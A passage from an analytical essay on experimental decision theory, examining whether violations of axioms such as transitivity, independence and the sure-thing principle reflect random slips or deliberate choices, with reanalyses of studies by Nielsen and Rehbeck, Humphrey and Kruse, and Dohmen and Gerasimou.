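Transitivity takes three choices. Say that she truly prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *a* to *c*. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers form a circle:

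- She wrongly picks *c* over *a* and gets the other two right. The probability is e(1 − e)².
- She wrongly picks *b* over *a* and *c* over *b*, and rightly picks *a* over *c*. The probability is e²(1 − e).

The sum is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e),

which is exactly half the rate for an axiom with two choices.

| Slips per choice (*e*) | Dominance | Two-choice axiom | Transitivity |
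|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 15% | 15% | 25.5% | 12.75% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 21% |

Someone who gets 85% of her choices right therefore violates independence in about a quarter of the tests, even if she fully accepts the axiom and her preferences never conflict with it. Violation rates are also a misleading way to compare how easy axioms are to obey. In the model, the same rate of slips produces half as many violations of transitivity as of independence, because most combinations of errors do not produce a circle.

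### Estimating the rate of slips

Asking people the same question twice gives an estimate of *e*. The correct answer is the same both times, so a person reverses her choice only if exactly one of the two answers is a slip. If the share of reversals is *r*, then r = 2e(1 − e), and solving for *e* gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The repetition axiom in the Ohio laboratory provides such a test. About 94 subjects had endorsed it, each with two opportunities to violate it, and together they produced 52 reversals. That makes *r* about 28% and *e* about 17%. If subjects slipped at the same rate on every question and had no other reason to violate an axiom, the violation rates for endorsers should have been as follows:

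| Axiom | Predicted from slips alone | Observed among endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 14% | 15% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 28% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 28% | 24% |
| Independence | 28% | 35% |
| Dominance | 17% | 49% |

(The prediction for independence of irrelevant alternatives treats the menus of three as choices between two lotteries. This is a reasonable approximation where the third lottery was a dominated decoy, which only one subject ever chose.)

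Slips could account for all the violations of transitivity and most of those of independence, but they fall far short of explaining the violations of dominance. A person who picks the worse lottery because she compares the two line by line will probably make the same mistake when asked again, so repeating the question does not reveal it. The 17% therefore measures only errors that vary from one occasion to the next.

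The estimate has other weaknesses. It comes from questions whose options have similar average payoffs, and people may slip more on these than on the transitivity questions with a clear best option. This may be why subjects satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives more often than the model predicts. The estimate will also be too low if some people slip more often than others. For example, if half of a group never slipped and the other half answered at random, the true average for *e* would be 25%. Reversals would also occur in 25% of cases, and from that the formula would give an *e* of only 15%.

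Indifference biases the estimate in the opposite direction, since a person who likes two lotteries equally can switch between them without making an error. Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for this by treating every lottery that a person chose from a menu, in any of five rounds, as one of her favourites from that menu. Under this reading, 26% of people had a single consistent ranking of all the lotteries across 75 decisions, but only 11% had one without any indifference. More than half of the perfectly consistent people had therefore changed at least one answer, and an experimenter who assumed that nobody is ever indifferent would have counted those changes as errors.

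The method can explain away too many inconsistencies. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that interpreting every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Requiring the indifferences to fit into one ranking across all menus limits this danger, because most people still fail the test.

### When slips look like a pattern

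Defenders of the Allais pattern can point out that violations mostly go in one direction, whereas random errors should go both ways. If everyone truly preferred Gambles 1 and 3 and slipped 15% of the time in each problem, 12.75% would choose 1 and 4, and another 12.75% would choose 2 and 3. But this symmetry depends on equal rates of slips. Suppose that people choose wrongly in 5% of cases in Allais's first problem, where one option is a certainty, and in 30% of cases in the second. Then

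- 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% choose Gambles 1 and 4, and
- 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% choose Gambles 2 and 3.

The Allais pattern is now eight times as common as its opposite, although everyone's true preferences satisfy expected utility theory. The imbalance disappears if as many people truly prefer Gambles 2 and 4 as prefer 1 and 3, because their slips have the opposite effect. Slips can therefore look like a systematic violation only if they are more common in one problem and more people truly prefer one pair of gambles than the other.

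People slip more often on some questions than on others. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested transitivity on five sets of three lotteries. People violated transitivity in 1.2% of cases in the easiest set, where dominance determines two of the three choices, and in 8.8% of cases in the hardest, where all three lotteries have the same average payoff. If all these violations were slips, *e* would be about 1% in the easiest set and 10% in the hardest, for the same people in the same session.

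Economists often model this by assuming that slips become more likely as two options become closer in expected utility. In the standard version, known as logit, a person chooses *p* over *q* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where *d* is the difference in expected utility divided by a number that measures how noisy her choices are. A large difference produces nearly certain choices, and a difference of zero produces a coin toss. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants described something similar, remarking that the choices that had broken the rule were also the ones that had been hardest to make.

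As Lim and Strzalecki explain, such noise can produce violations that look like genuine departures from expected utility. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example from 1979, only 20% of people chose an 80% chance of 4,000 over 3,000 for sure, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair mixes each of the original options with a 75% chance of nothing, which divides the difference in expected utility by four. Choices should therefore move closer to an even split, and the share taking the larger prize should rise even if nobody's preferences violate independence.

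The logit formula also limits how far the share can rise. If everyone were alike, it would go from 20% to 41%. If people differ in their tastes and in how noisy their choices are, it could reach at most about 44%. So noise of this kind could explain about half of the observed rise.

Allais's own problems are harder to explain in this way. In each problem, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and the problems differ only in what that outcome is. The difference in expected utility is therefore the same between Gambles 1 and 2 as between Gambles 3 and 4. If slips depended only on this difference, people would choose Gamble 1 as often as Gamble 3, and the two kinds of violation would be equally common. Slips could still produce the imbalance if some other feature, such as the certain amount it offers, made the first problem easier.

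### What repetition removes

If violations are slips, they should become rarer as people get used to a task. Dohmen and Gerasimou designed their experiment to test whether this happens without feedback. Each person saw the same 15 menus, with two to four lotteries in each, five times. Nobody learned what a lottery had paid until the end. Participants could decline to choose from a menu, but if the computer later picked that menu for payment, they had to choose after all and lost £0.50 or €0.50. Nobody could leave during the first hour, so there was little to gain from rushing.

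| People who violated the axiom at least once | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 62% | 33% |
| Transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Dominance | 7% | 3% |
| Independence | 32% | 25% |

Violation levels are not comparable between axioms, because people had 20 opportunities per round to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives and only one to violate independence. The changes between rounds are more informative. Violations of independence fell by less than a quarter, which could be due to chance (p = 0.060), while violations of the other three axioms fell by about half. People did not become more consistent by spending longer on each choice, since they took 20.7 seconds per decision in the first round and 8.1 in the last.

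Few of the violations of transitivity and dominance seem to express settled preferences. About 8% of people chose a dominated lottery at some point, but nobody chose the dominated lottery in a pair all five times, and nobody had the same cycle of three preferences in every round. Someone who deliberately rejected either axiom for these lotteries should have repeated the same violation every time.

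The remaining violations of independence are harder to interpret. Repetition gives people practice at evaluating each lottery, but it does not reveal that C1 is a coin flip between B1 and nothing, so a person who misses this in the first round may still miss it in the fifth. She would then keep violating the axiom, as would someone with a stable preference that conflicts with independence.

Some people violated independence by declining to choose, rather than by choosing the opposite lottery. Dohmen and Gerasimou count it as a violation if someone chooses between B1 and B2 but declines to choose between C1 and C2. Over the five rounds, people declined 192 times to choose between C1 and C2, but only 59 times to choose between B1 and B2. At least 133 of the 430 violations of independence must therefore have come from people who declined the harder-looking choice, between C1 and C2. How often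 people declined barely changed from round to round, which helps to explain why independence improved so little.

Among people who started out inconsistent, those who became consistent with repetition scored higher on a 16-question test of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online sample, more reflective people were relatively more willing to give up the independence axiom. These findings are compatible, because becoming consistent across familiar menus is different from deciding what to do about an axiom one has broken.

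People may also become more consistent while thinking about a single choice. A dominated decoy can attract buyers to the product that dominates it, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives if they would choose a rival product without the decoy. Paolo Crosetto and Alexia Gaudeul reported in 2023 that this effect declines as people revise their first, fast choices. A violation that disappears with a little more time, without anyone mentioning an axiom, was probably not deliberate. A violation that persists may also be unintended, since more time helps little if someone keeps making the same comparison.

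### Consistency from one task to another

An economist could measure a person's rate of slips once and correct for it elsewhere only if people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China chose in two settings. They used records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months, and had the same people make 22 decisions about risk. In each decision, a participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, and chance determined which account paid out.

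The test of consistency uses prices. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* in January, when basket *y* would have cost less. In February she buys *y*, when *x* would have cost less. The first purchase suggests she prefers *x* to *y* and the second suggests the reverse, so no stable ranking explains both. A consistency score of 1 means she never contradicts herself in this way, directly or through a longer chain of purchases. With a score of 0.95, her purchases fit a stable ranking if we ignore alternatives that would have saved her less than 5%.

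Consistency in the supermarket was not correlated with consistency in the risk task, and three other scoring methods gave the same result. Chen and colleagues then gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks, one about risk, one about sharing money and one about food. Consistency scores on these tasks were moderately correlated, most strongly between risk and sharing. Within the supermarket, consistency had low to moderate correlations across types of food and across periods.

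Poor measurement probably explains part of this, because two very noisy scores cannot correlate strongly. Suppose, for illustration, that repeating the risk task would give scores that correlate at 0.5 with the original ones, and that the same correlation for supermarket scores would be 0.2. Then even if the two scores reflected exactly the same ability, they would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. A correlation of that size would still be easy to detect among 1,055 people, so this much noise would not completely hide a common ability.

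Supermarket purchases can also look inconsistent when nobody has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues find that the consistency of these purchases varies with the season, the time of day and discounts. A shopper may want stew in winter and salad in summer, but the test assumes that preferences stay the same. In the experiment, consistency depended more on practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability.

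The rate of slips therefore seems to depend on the situation as well as the person. Someone who rarely contradicts herself when choosing between tokens in a laboratory may do so often when buying vegetables, so the 17% estimated from repeated lotteries in Ohio cannot be used as her error rate at the supermarket.

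## What happens when people hear arguments for and against an axiom

People who violate an axiom by mistake should be willing to correct their choices once they see the problem, but those who had a reason for their choices may keep them even after hearing the case for the axiom. Several experimenters have therefore given people arguments for an axiom and let them choose again, and some also presented arguments against it. If a person drops an axiom as soon as she hears a good case against it, her endorsement is a poor guide to what she will do when the same reasons occur to her in ordinary life.

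### The first experiments

MacCrimmon, the earliest of these experimenters, held free-form discussions with participants about several axioms and reported them in 1968, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. This format lets an interviewer find out what someone has misunderstood and explain it again, but each participant hears a slightly different case.

In 1974 Moskowitz studied how feedback and the way a problem is presented affect choices in Allais's problems and in similar ones by the French economist Morlat. According to Mongin, Morlat had anticipated the Allais paradox.

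Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published their experiment in the same year and used written arguments, so that everyone in a group read the same thing. As Dietrich and colleagues describe it, 29 people made hypothetical choices in Allais's two problems, which listed only prizes and probabilities. Seventeen people chose the Allais pattern, and the other 12 took the less risky gamble both times. The 17 then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by "Dr S", and the 12 read an argument for the Allais pattern by "Dr A", both fictional. When given the chance to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their original choices. Dr A's argument was marginally more persuasive than Dr S's.

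A majority of 12 people gives only a rough estimate of how many people in general would resist Dr A. If 8 of the 12 had resisted him, for example, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 35% to 90%. The participants also faced no penalty for keeping an answer they no longer believed in.

### A larger experiment with real money

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück and published the results in 2024. Participants joined an online meeting, made 32 choices between lotteries and received the outcome of one of them, picked at random. They earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part.

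Two of the problems tested the sure-thing principle. Each showed its options as strips of a hundred numbered tickets, much like Savage's table. In both, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose, so the options differed only on the first 25 tickets. As in Allais's problems, the Allais pattern was to choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second.

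The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants answered the two problems, mixed in random order with 28 others.
2. They saw the two problems again, together with their own answers.
3. Those who had violated the principle read an argument for following it. Those who had satisfied it read an argument for the Allais pattern.
4. Everyone answered the two problems once more, for money.

The other 28 problems came from six well-known studies and were included to check that people behaved online as they do in a laboratory. Humphrey and Kruse used them to run 12 tests of expected utility theory, and found significant violations like those in the original studies in nine.

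At first 87 people satisfied the sure-thing principle and 60 violated it. Their second answers were:

| First answers | Argument they read | Then satisfied the principle | Then chose the Allais pattern | Then chose the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the principle (87) | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated it (60) | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone (147) | | 86 | 50 | 11 |

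The number of people who violated the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61, or about 41% both times. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that violations persist after people hear the argument for the principle, as Slovic and Tversky had found, and that Allais was right to call them reasonable.

The rate stayed steady even though 65 people, or 44%, switched between satisfying the principle and violating it. More than half of the original violators later satisfied it. Only 17 people chose the Allais pattern both times.

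The violation rate also stayed level partly because of how many people started on each side. Thirty-three of the 87 adherents (38%) moved to a violation and 32 of the 60 violators (53%) moved to adherence, so the number of violators barely changed. If 80 people in a group of 100 had violated the principle at first and the same percentages had switched, about 43 violators would have moved to adherence and about 8 adherents to a violation, reducing the violation rate from 80% to 45%. Everyone who began by satisfying the principle read a case against it, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen if everyone read only the case for it.

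### Which argument persuaded more people

The arguments changed the kind of violation much more than the amount, producing an Allais paradox in a group that had not shown one before. In the first answers, the Allais pattern and its opposite were about equally common. In the second, the Allais pattern outnumbered its opposite 50 to 11, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance.

Humphrey and Kruse explain this by comparing the people who switched in each direction. Thirty-one went from satisfying the principle to the Allais pattern, and 16 went the other way. If both switches were equally likely, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). They infer that Allais's argument was systematically more persuasive than Savage's.

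That does not follow, because many more people could switch from adherence to the Allais pattern than the other way. All 87 adherents read Allais's argument, and 31 of them (36%) switched. At least 33 people began with the Allais pattern and read Savage's argument, of whom 17 kept the pattern and 16 switched to adherence. The total could be as high as 42, if all nine people in the table who violated the principle at first and ended with the opposite pattern had begun with Allais's. Savage's argument therefore persuaded between 38% and 48% of those who began with the Allais pattern, which makes it, if anything, slightly more persuasive than Allais's. The 3% result shows only that the Allais pattern gained more people than it lost to adherence.

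Savage's argument was even more successful with people who had started with the opposite pattern. There were between 18 and 27 of them, and 16, or at least 59%, switched to adhering to the axiom. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for the opposite pattern, and they suggest that people treat violations as mistakes when there is no argument for them. The evidence for this appealing idea is thin. The published counts allow actual rates of 59% for the opposite pattern and 48% for the Allais pattern, and a gap of that size in groups this small could easily be chance.

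### What repetition alone might have done

Some of these people would have changed their answers even without reading an argument. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people became more consistent over five rounds without being given any arguments. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* lists several other studies in which people revisited earlier choices, and reports that doing so tends to bring their choices closer to expected utility theory.

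Humphrey and Kruse had no group that repeated the two problems without an argument, so their results do not separate the effect of reading from the effect of choosing again. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that whether a person violated the principle the second time had nothing to do with whether she had done so the first time. Since 61 of the 147 violated it in the end, we would expect

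60 × 61/147 ≈ 25

of the original violators to do so again. The actual number was 28, and a gap of three could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). The people who violated the principle twice are therefore barely more numerous than they would be if everyone had answered afresh and forgotten the first round.

This pattern has two possible explanations. People may have chosen carelessly, so that many violations were slips they might not repeat. Or they may have had firm preferences and changed them because each person read an argument against the choice she had just made. Researchers could test between these explanations by having a group choose again without reading any argument. If about half of the violators in that group also switched to following the axiom, Savage's argument would have had no effect.

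The direction of the switches suggests that Allais's argument changed people's choices. Of the 33 adherents who became violators, 31 switched to the pattern that the argument supports and two switched to its opposite. If the switches had been slips that were equally likely in both problems, the two patterns would have been about equally common. Slips can be more common in one problem than in the other, but the two kinds of violation were about equally frequent when participants first answered these problems. Allais's argument therefore probably caused most of the 31 switches.

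No similar check is possible for Savage's argument, because people would switch to following the axiom whether the argument persuaded them or they were only correcting a slip. Participants also saw the two problems together before answering again, whereas at first the problems had been scattered among 28 others. Seeing them side by side may have been enough to make some people consistent.

### Clear arguments and polite participants

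A person can keep her choices after reading an argument because she disagrees with it or because she did not follow it. The choices Humphrey and Kruse recorded don't show which reason applied. Savage's argument may also have been harder to follow than Allais's. To follow Savage, one has to see that the two problems become identical once the shared tickets are removed. But one can accept Allais's argument that it is sensible to play safe in one problem and take a risk in the other without working out how the problems are related.

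The switching rates can't show whether Savage's argument persuaded fewer people because some didn't understand it. An excellent argument that only half the readers understood could persuade as many people as a mediocre one that everybody understood. It would help to ask a few comprehension questions, such as which tickets pay the same under both options, and to have people state the argument in their own words before they choose again.

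People may also switch to be agreeable. Participants read on screen that they were about to see how "some economists" would interpret their behaviour, and some may not have wanted to look as if they were ignoring expert advice. However, they also read on the same screen that they had no obligation to follow the economists and that there were no right or wrong answers.

Humphrey and Kruse give two reasons to think that politeness does not explain their results. First, 53% of people who read Savage's argument switched to adherence, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument switched to his pattern (p = 0.033). If people were only being polite, the two arguments should have persuaded equal shares of their readers. Second, in a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse found no difference in switching between people who read only the argument against their own choices and people who read both arguments.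 If readers simply did what they were advised to do, the first group should have switched more often, since the second group received contradictory advice.

The thesis result is the stronger of the two. The unequal rates show only that equal politeness in both groups cannot fully explain the switching. Violators might have been more suggestible than adherents, or more careless and so more likely to switch anyway. If second answers were unrelated to first answers, 59% of violators would have moved to adherence and 41% of adherents to a violation, so the rates would have differed even without persuasion or politeness.

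Real money gave participants only a small reason to ignore advice they disagreed with, because each choice had a one in 32 chance of counting for payment. If a participant valued her preferred option at €1 more than the other, choosing the other to please the experimenter cost her about three cents on average.

In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse announced a follow-up on problems like Kahneman and Tversky's pair with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, their 2024 and 2025 papers together show that people often stick with choices that violate an axiom and regard those choices as reasonable. Humphrey and Meickmann obtained similar results in 2022 for an axiom about time, which requires that delaying two future payments by the same period not change which one a person chooses.

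### Gilboa's criterion

All these experiments assume that a person's response to an argument can show whether her earlier choice was irrational. In 2010, Itzhak Gilboa defined behaviour as rational for a person if, "when confronted with the analysis of her behaviour", she does not wish to change it, and irrational if she does (quoted in Dietrich and colleagues). On this view, decision theorists should preach their theory, and it succeeds as a guide to rational choice if people who hear it want to change what they did.

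The criterion is attractive for public policy because it lets each person judge her own choices. Governments sometimes use nudges, such as default options, to steer people's choices, and defend them as preventing what people would themselves call mistakes. Humphrey and Kruse argue that their results rule out this defence for nudges towards the sure-thing principle. That conclusion seems too strong, because 32 of the 60 people who violated the principle changed their answers to satisfy it. The defence might hold for many of the violators but not for the rest, and a nudge applied to everyone would steer both groups.

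Gilboa recognised that, awkwardly, his criterion can make the same choices rational or irrational depending on how well someone explains the argument against them. Suppose a woman reads Savage's argument and takes it to mean that tickets 26 to 100 are unlikely to come up. She sees that this is false, because they make up three quarters of the tickets, and keeps her choices. By Gilboa's criterion, her choices are rational for her. The next day a better teacher explains that those tickets don't matter because they pay the same under both options. She now wants to change one of her answers, so her original choices have become irrational, although her tastes and the lotteries haven't changed.

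This is why the definition of a mistake includes understanding. Under that definition the woman was mistaken all along, and the first explanation failed to reveal it. But the definition is hard to apply, because an experimenter can easily check that someone has read an argument but not that she has understood it. If he counts people as understanding only when they agree, the test is circular, because nobody can then count as both understanding the axiom and rejecting it.

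The criterion also depends on which analysis people hear. Dietrich and colleagues take Gilboa to mean an analysis based on classical decision theory. But 31 people in Osnabrück whose choices satisfied that theory switched to Allais's pattern after reading his analysis. If his analysis counts too, their original choices were irrational for them, even though those choices were consistent. Some might have switched back after reading a reply from Savage. A verdict is not very useful if it depends on which argument people read last, so a better test would give people both arguments, with replies, and continue until nobody wanted to change their choices. One of Kruse's groups read both arguments, which is a step in this direction.

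Gilboa has since sounded less hopeful about preaching. In *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) write that there is ample evidence of managers failing to follow decision theory's prescriptions "even when these are explained to them". Under a strict reading of the criterion, much of that behaviour would be rational if the managers did not wish to change it. But they might wish to follow the theory and find it too difficult to apply.

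### Can an experiment settle what is rational?

Allais called his own test "the experimental definition of rationality". In Mongin's interpretation, the experimenter collects people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and uses the judgements to identify who is rational. He then looks at which rules these people accept. A rule gains support if some of them accept it, so its authority comes from people already judged to be rational.

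This avoids giving a confused participant as much weight as a careful one, but the result depends on how the experimenter identifies the rational people. If they must satisfy the sure-thing principle to count as rational, the test will support the principle by definition. If the experimenter uses Allais's weaker definition of rationality, rational people may choose the Allais pattern, which violates the principle. The test therefore needs a standard of rationality that both sides can accept before they see the results.

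Savage would probably have denied that majority opinion could settle whether the sure-thing principle is a requirement of rationality. Dietrich and colleagues imagined in 2020 that someone had repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment on a much larger scale with the same result. For a follower of Gilboa, they wrote, this would be evidence that the principle is not a requirement of rationality for most people. But Savage thought of it as something like a rule of logic, which remains valid even if many people reject it. In their view, his own preferences mattered to him because he felt he could not in good faith defend a principle that he wanted, on reflection, to violate. The psychologist Jonathan Baron similarly argues that philosophical debate alone should settle how people ought to choose, since a standard adjusted to match behaviour can no longer be used to detect errors in it.

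Friedman and Savage's argument about behaviour doesn't depend on whether the axioms are correct. It needs people to find the axioms appealing and to act accordingly. An argument that changes people's minds about an axiom is therefore evidence about how strongly the axiom appeals to them, even if the argument is bad.

### Endorsers who hear the other side

According to the last of the five bridging premises, a person who endorses an axiom lets it prevail over competing motives. Allais's argument would be a hard test of this premise, since it gives people a respectable reason to violate the axiom. But neither Slovic and Tversky nor Humphrey and Kruse first asked people to accept or refuse the sure-thing principle as a rule for their choices. They assigned the arguments according to how people had chosen, and the 87 people whose choices initially satisfied the principle may have included many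 who had no opinion about it.

Without knowing how many Osnabrück participants endorsed the sure-thing principle at the start, we can't tell whether any endorsers violated it after reading one of the arguments. In Ohio, 83% of subjects chose to have their decisions made according to independence. At that rate, about 122 of the Osnabrück participants would have endorsed the sure-thing principle. Only 86 people satisfied it in their second answers, so at least 36 endorsers, or 30%, would have violated it. In Bonn, only 40% of subjects endorsed branch independence. At that rate, there would have been 59 endorsers in Osnabrück, and all of them could have been among the 86 who satisfied the principle.

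Even the higher figure would not refute the premise. Some of the 31 people who adopted Allais's pattern after reading his argument may never have endorsed the principle. Others may have been persuaded to reject it before they chose, rather than letting a competing motive override it. A person's choice would count against the premise only if she still endorsed the principle and knowingly acted against it. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask her about the principle again after her second choice.

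If many people are like the woman whose mind was changed, the problem for Friedman and Savage lies earlier in their argument. Samuelson's coin toss, for example, gives people a reason to accept independence but no reason to reject it. A person who endorses an axiom after hearing only one side may be sincere. But if a paragraph by Allais is enough to change her mind, her endorsement predicts her choices only until she thinks of his reason herself, which she may well do when she could simply take a large sum.

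## What people do when shown that their choices conflict with an axiom

Friedman and Savage assumed that people would not deliberately violate an axiom that appeals to them. Violation rates can't test this assumption, because someone may break an axiom without realizing it. To test it, an experimenter has to find people who endorsed an axiom and then violated it, show them the conflict, and see whether they keep their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in the last part of their laboratory experiment in Ohio.

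### The revision stage

Each subject had already selected the rules she wanted used to make choices for her and had made her own lottery choices. The computer then showed her each conflict between her rules and her choices, one at a time. Suppose she had selected independence of irrelevant alternatives and had picked a 20% chance of $10 from a menu of three lotteries. When the menu contained only that lottery and one of the others, a 40% chance of $6, she had picked the 40% chance. The screen showed both choices next to the drawing of the rule, with each lottery matched to a coloured circle. A note explained which choice the rule required instead.

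A subject could change either lottery choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Her earlier decisions were the default, so leaving them unchanged took no effort. Subjects faced six of these screens on average, and some faced as many as 22. When a subject removed a conflict, Nielsen and Rehbeck inferred that one of her original decisions had been a mistake, since she knew more when she revised it than when she made it.

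There were 468 conflicts with axioms that subjects had endorsed:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Consistency (repetition) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
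| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |

("Other" covers subjects who changed their lotteries but still had a conflict, and those who changed both the lotteries and the rule.)

When subjects resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom they had endorsed by either changing the choices or giving up the axiom, but not both, they changed the choices 79% of the time. This supports Friedman and Savage.

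The totals depend heavily on dominance, which accounted for 41% of the conflicts. Subjects changed their lottery choices in 59% of the remaining conflicts, dropped the axiom in 7% and left the conflict unresolved in 29%.

The result for transitivity comes mostly from a single task. On separate screens, subjects chose between a lottery (a 75% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $5) and each of six sure amounts from $14 to $16.50. Someone who takes $14 over the lottery, but the lottery over $15, violates transitivity, because she surely prefers $15 to $14. According to the question-by-question counts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, this task produced 32 of the 41 transitivity conflicts, and subjects corrected 22 of them. The error is easy to recognise once the six choices are side by side.

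### Would people revise to fit any rule?

Subjects who learn that they have broken a rule may feel they ought to follow it, regardless of its content. The control axioms, which reverse the real ones, test for this. Subjects had 124 conflicts with control axioms they had selected. They changed their lottery choices to fit the control axiom in 20% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 35% and left the conflict unresolved in 33%.

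Subjects were about as likely to leave a conflict unresolved when it involved a control rule as when it involved a real axiom, but they resolved the two kinds differently. When they resolved a conflict with a control rule, they did so in favor of the rule only 36% of the time.

People who select a control rule, which contradicts an axiom, may differ from other people in many ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at subjects who had selected both an axiom and its control. These subjects changed their lottery choices in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the control. When shown the two rules together, about 70% gave up exactly one, and nearly nine in ten of those gave up the control.

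The online experiment, which tested only independence, gave a different result:

| | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Control version | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

People treated the axiom and its opposite almost identically (p = 0.788). Nielsen and Rehbeck correctly point out that inattentive answers make any two sets of results look more alike, but inattention probably can't explain all of the similarity. If everyone who selected the control (25% of people) was careless, careless people would make up about a third of the 75% who selected independence. If the other two thirds had corrected their violations much more often than careless people did, the overall correction rate for independence should have been clearly above 31%. This rough calculation suggests that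 even attentive people corrected fewer than half of their violations of independence.

### A reanalysis of each axiom

The Ohio results have been influential. Bayle and colleagues checked 86 papers that cite them and found that 55 use them to support or motivate treating violations as mistakes, or as evidence that people are willing to correct their violations. Few of these papers discuss whether this holds for every axiom.

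Bayle and colleagues argue that the original comparison gives too much weight to people with many violations and to axioms with many questions. They instead calculated the share of violations that each person corrected by changing lottery choices, separately for each axiom. With all the axioms combined, subjects still corrected their choices more often for real axioms than for controls. When Bayle and colleagues tested each axiom separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas the original method also found a significant difference for branch independence.

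Subjects changed their lotteries in 79% of conflicts with the repetition axiom and 43% of conflicts with its control. The gap was similar for branch independence. But there were only seven conflicts with the control for repetition and eight for branch independence, which is too few to show much. For dominance, the gap was reversed, with changes in 29% of conflicts with the axiom and 44% with the control, though the control again had few conflicts (16). For independence, the rates in the laboratory were 34% for the axiom and 24% for the control, but there was no gap in the much larger online sample.

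Bayle and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is no evidence that people see violations of these four axioms as mistakes. Comparing an axiom with its control shows whether people are more willing to obey the axiom than its opposite, but not what they think of their violations. Subjects corrected 41 of 52 violations of the repetition axiom and never responded by simply dropping it, which is hard to interpret as anything other than fixing mistakes.

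Bayle and colleagues also offer two explanations for why people keep their violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or the axiom may be so complex that they can't recognise a violation even when they see it on the screen. The violations they keep would be deliberate only under the first explanation. The revision choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Their own online experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 people. They changed the lotteries so that each conflict involved a separate pair of choices, which made it clear which choices a person could revise. People who had endorsed and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control (p < 0.001). This replicated the difference Nielsen and Rehbeck found, but people corrected far fewer violations than the Ohio subjects, who by the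 same measure had corrected 71% for the axiom and 17% for the control. Carelessness may explain part of the drop, since half of the online participants had endorsed the control.

### Conflicts that people leave in place

The 37% of Ohio conflicts that subjects left unresolved matter most for Friedman and Savage's assumption. A subject who understood the screen, still endorsed the axiom and kept her choices was violating it deliberately. If all the unresolved conflicts were like this, people would knowingly violate axioms they endorse quite often. But some subjects may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired or didn't understand the screen.

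Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. Subjects left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.148). In the treatment that charged $1 for choosing without a rule, where subjects had more conflicts to go through, the share left in place rose from 33% to 65% (p < 0.001).

The charge may have had another effect. That treatment also happened to produce 468 conflicts, and subjects resolved them as follows:

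| | No charge | $1 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lotteries to fit the axiom | 218 (47%) | 209 (45%) |
| Dropped the axiom | 59 (13%) | 20 (4%) |
| Left the conflict | 175 (37%) | 229 (49%) |

With the charge, subjects changed their lotteries about as often as before, but they dropped the axiom much less often and left more conflicts in place. Dropping it presumably meant paying $1 to choose unaided if that decision counted. Some subjects may have disagreed with the axiom in a particular case, but not enough to pay $1, so they kept both the axiom and their lotteries. If so, they did not leave the conflicts in place only because they were tired.

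Fatigue also can't explain why subjects left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity. In the online experiment, people could not leave a conflict in place by doing nothing. They had to say whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted their original lotteries or the ones the rule would choose. They still kept both the rule and their original lotteries in 40% of the conflicts with independence. People who kept both took 27 seconds on average to make their first click, about the same as people who changed their lotteries (28 seconds), so they don't seem to have rushed.

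A lack of incentive is a more plausible explanation in the laboratory. One of the dominance questions offered these lotteries:

| | Low prize | Middle prize | High prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 5%: $1.25 | 5%: $1.50 | 90%: $9.75 |
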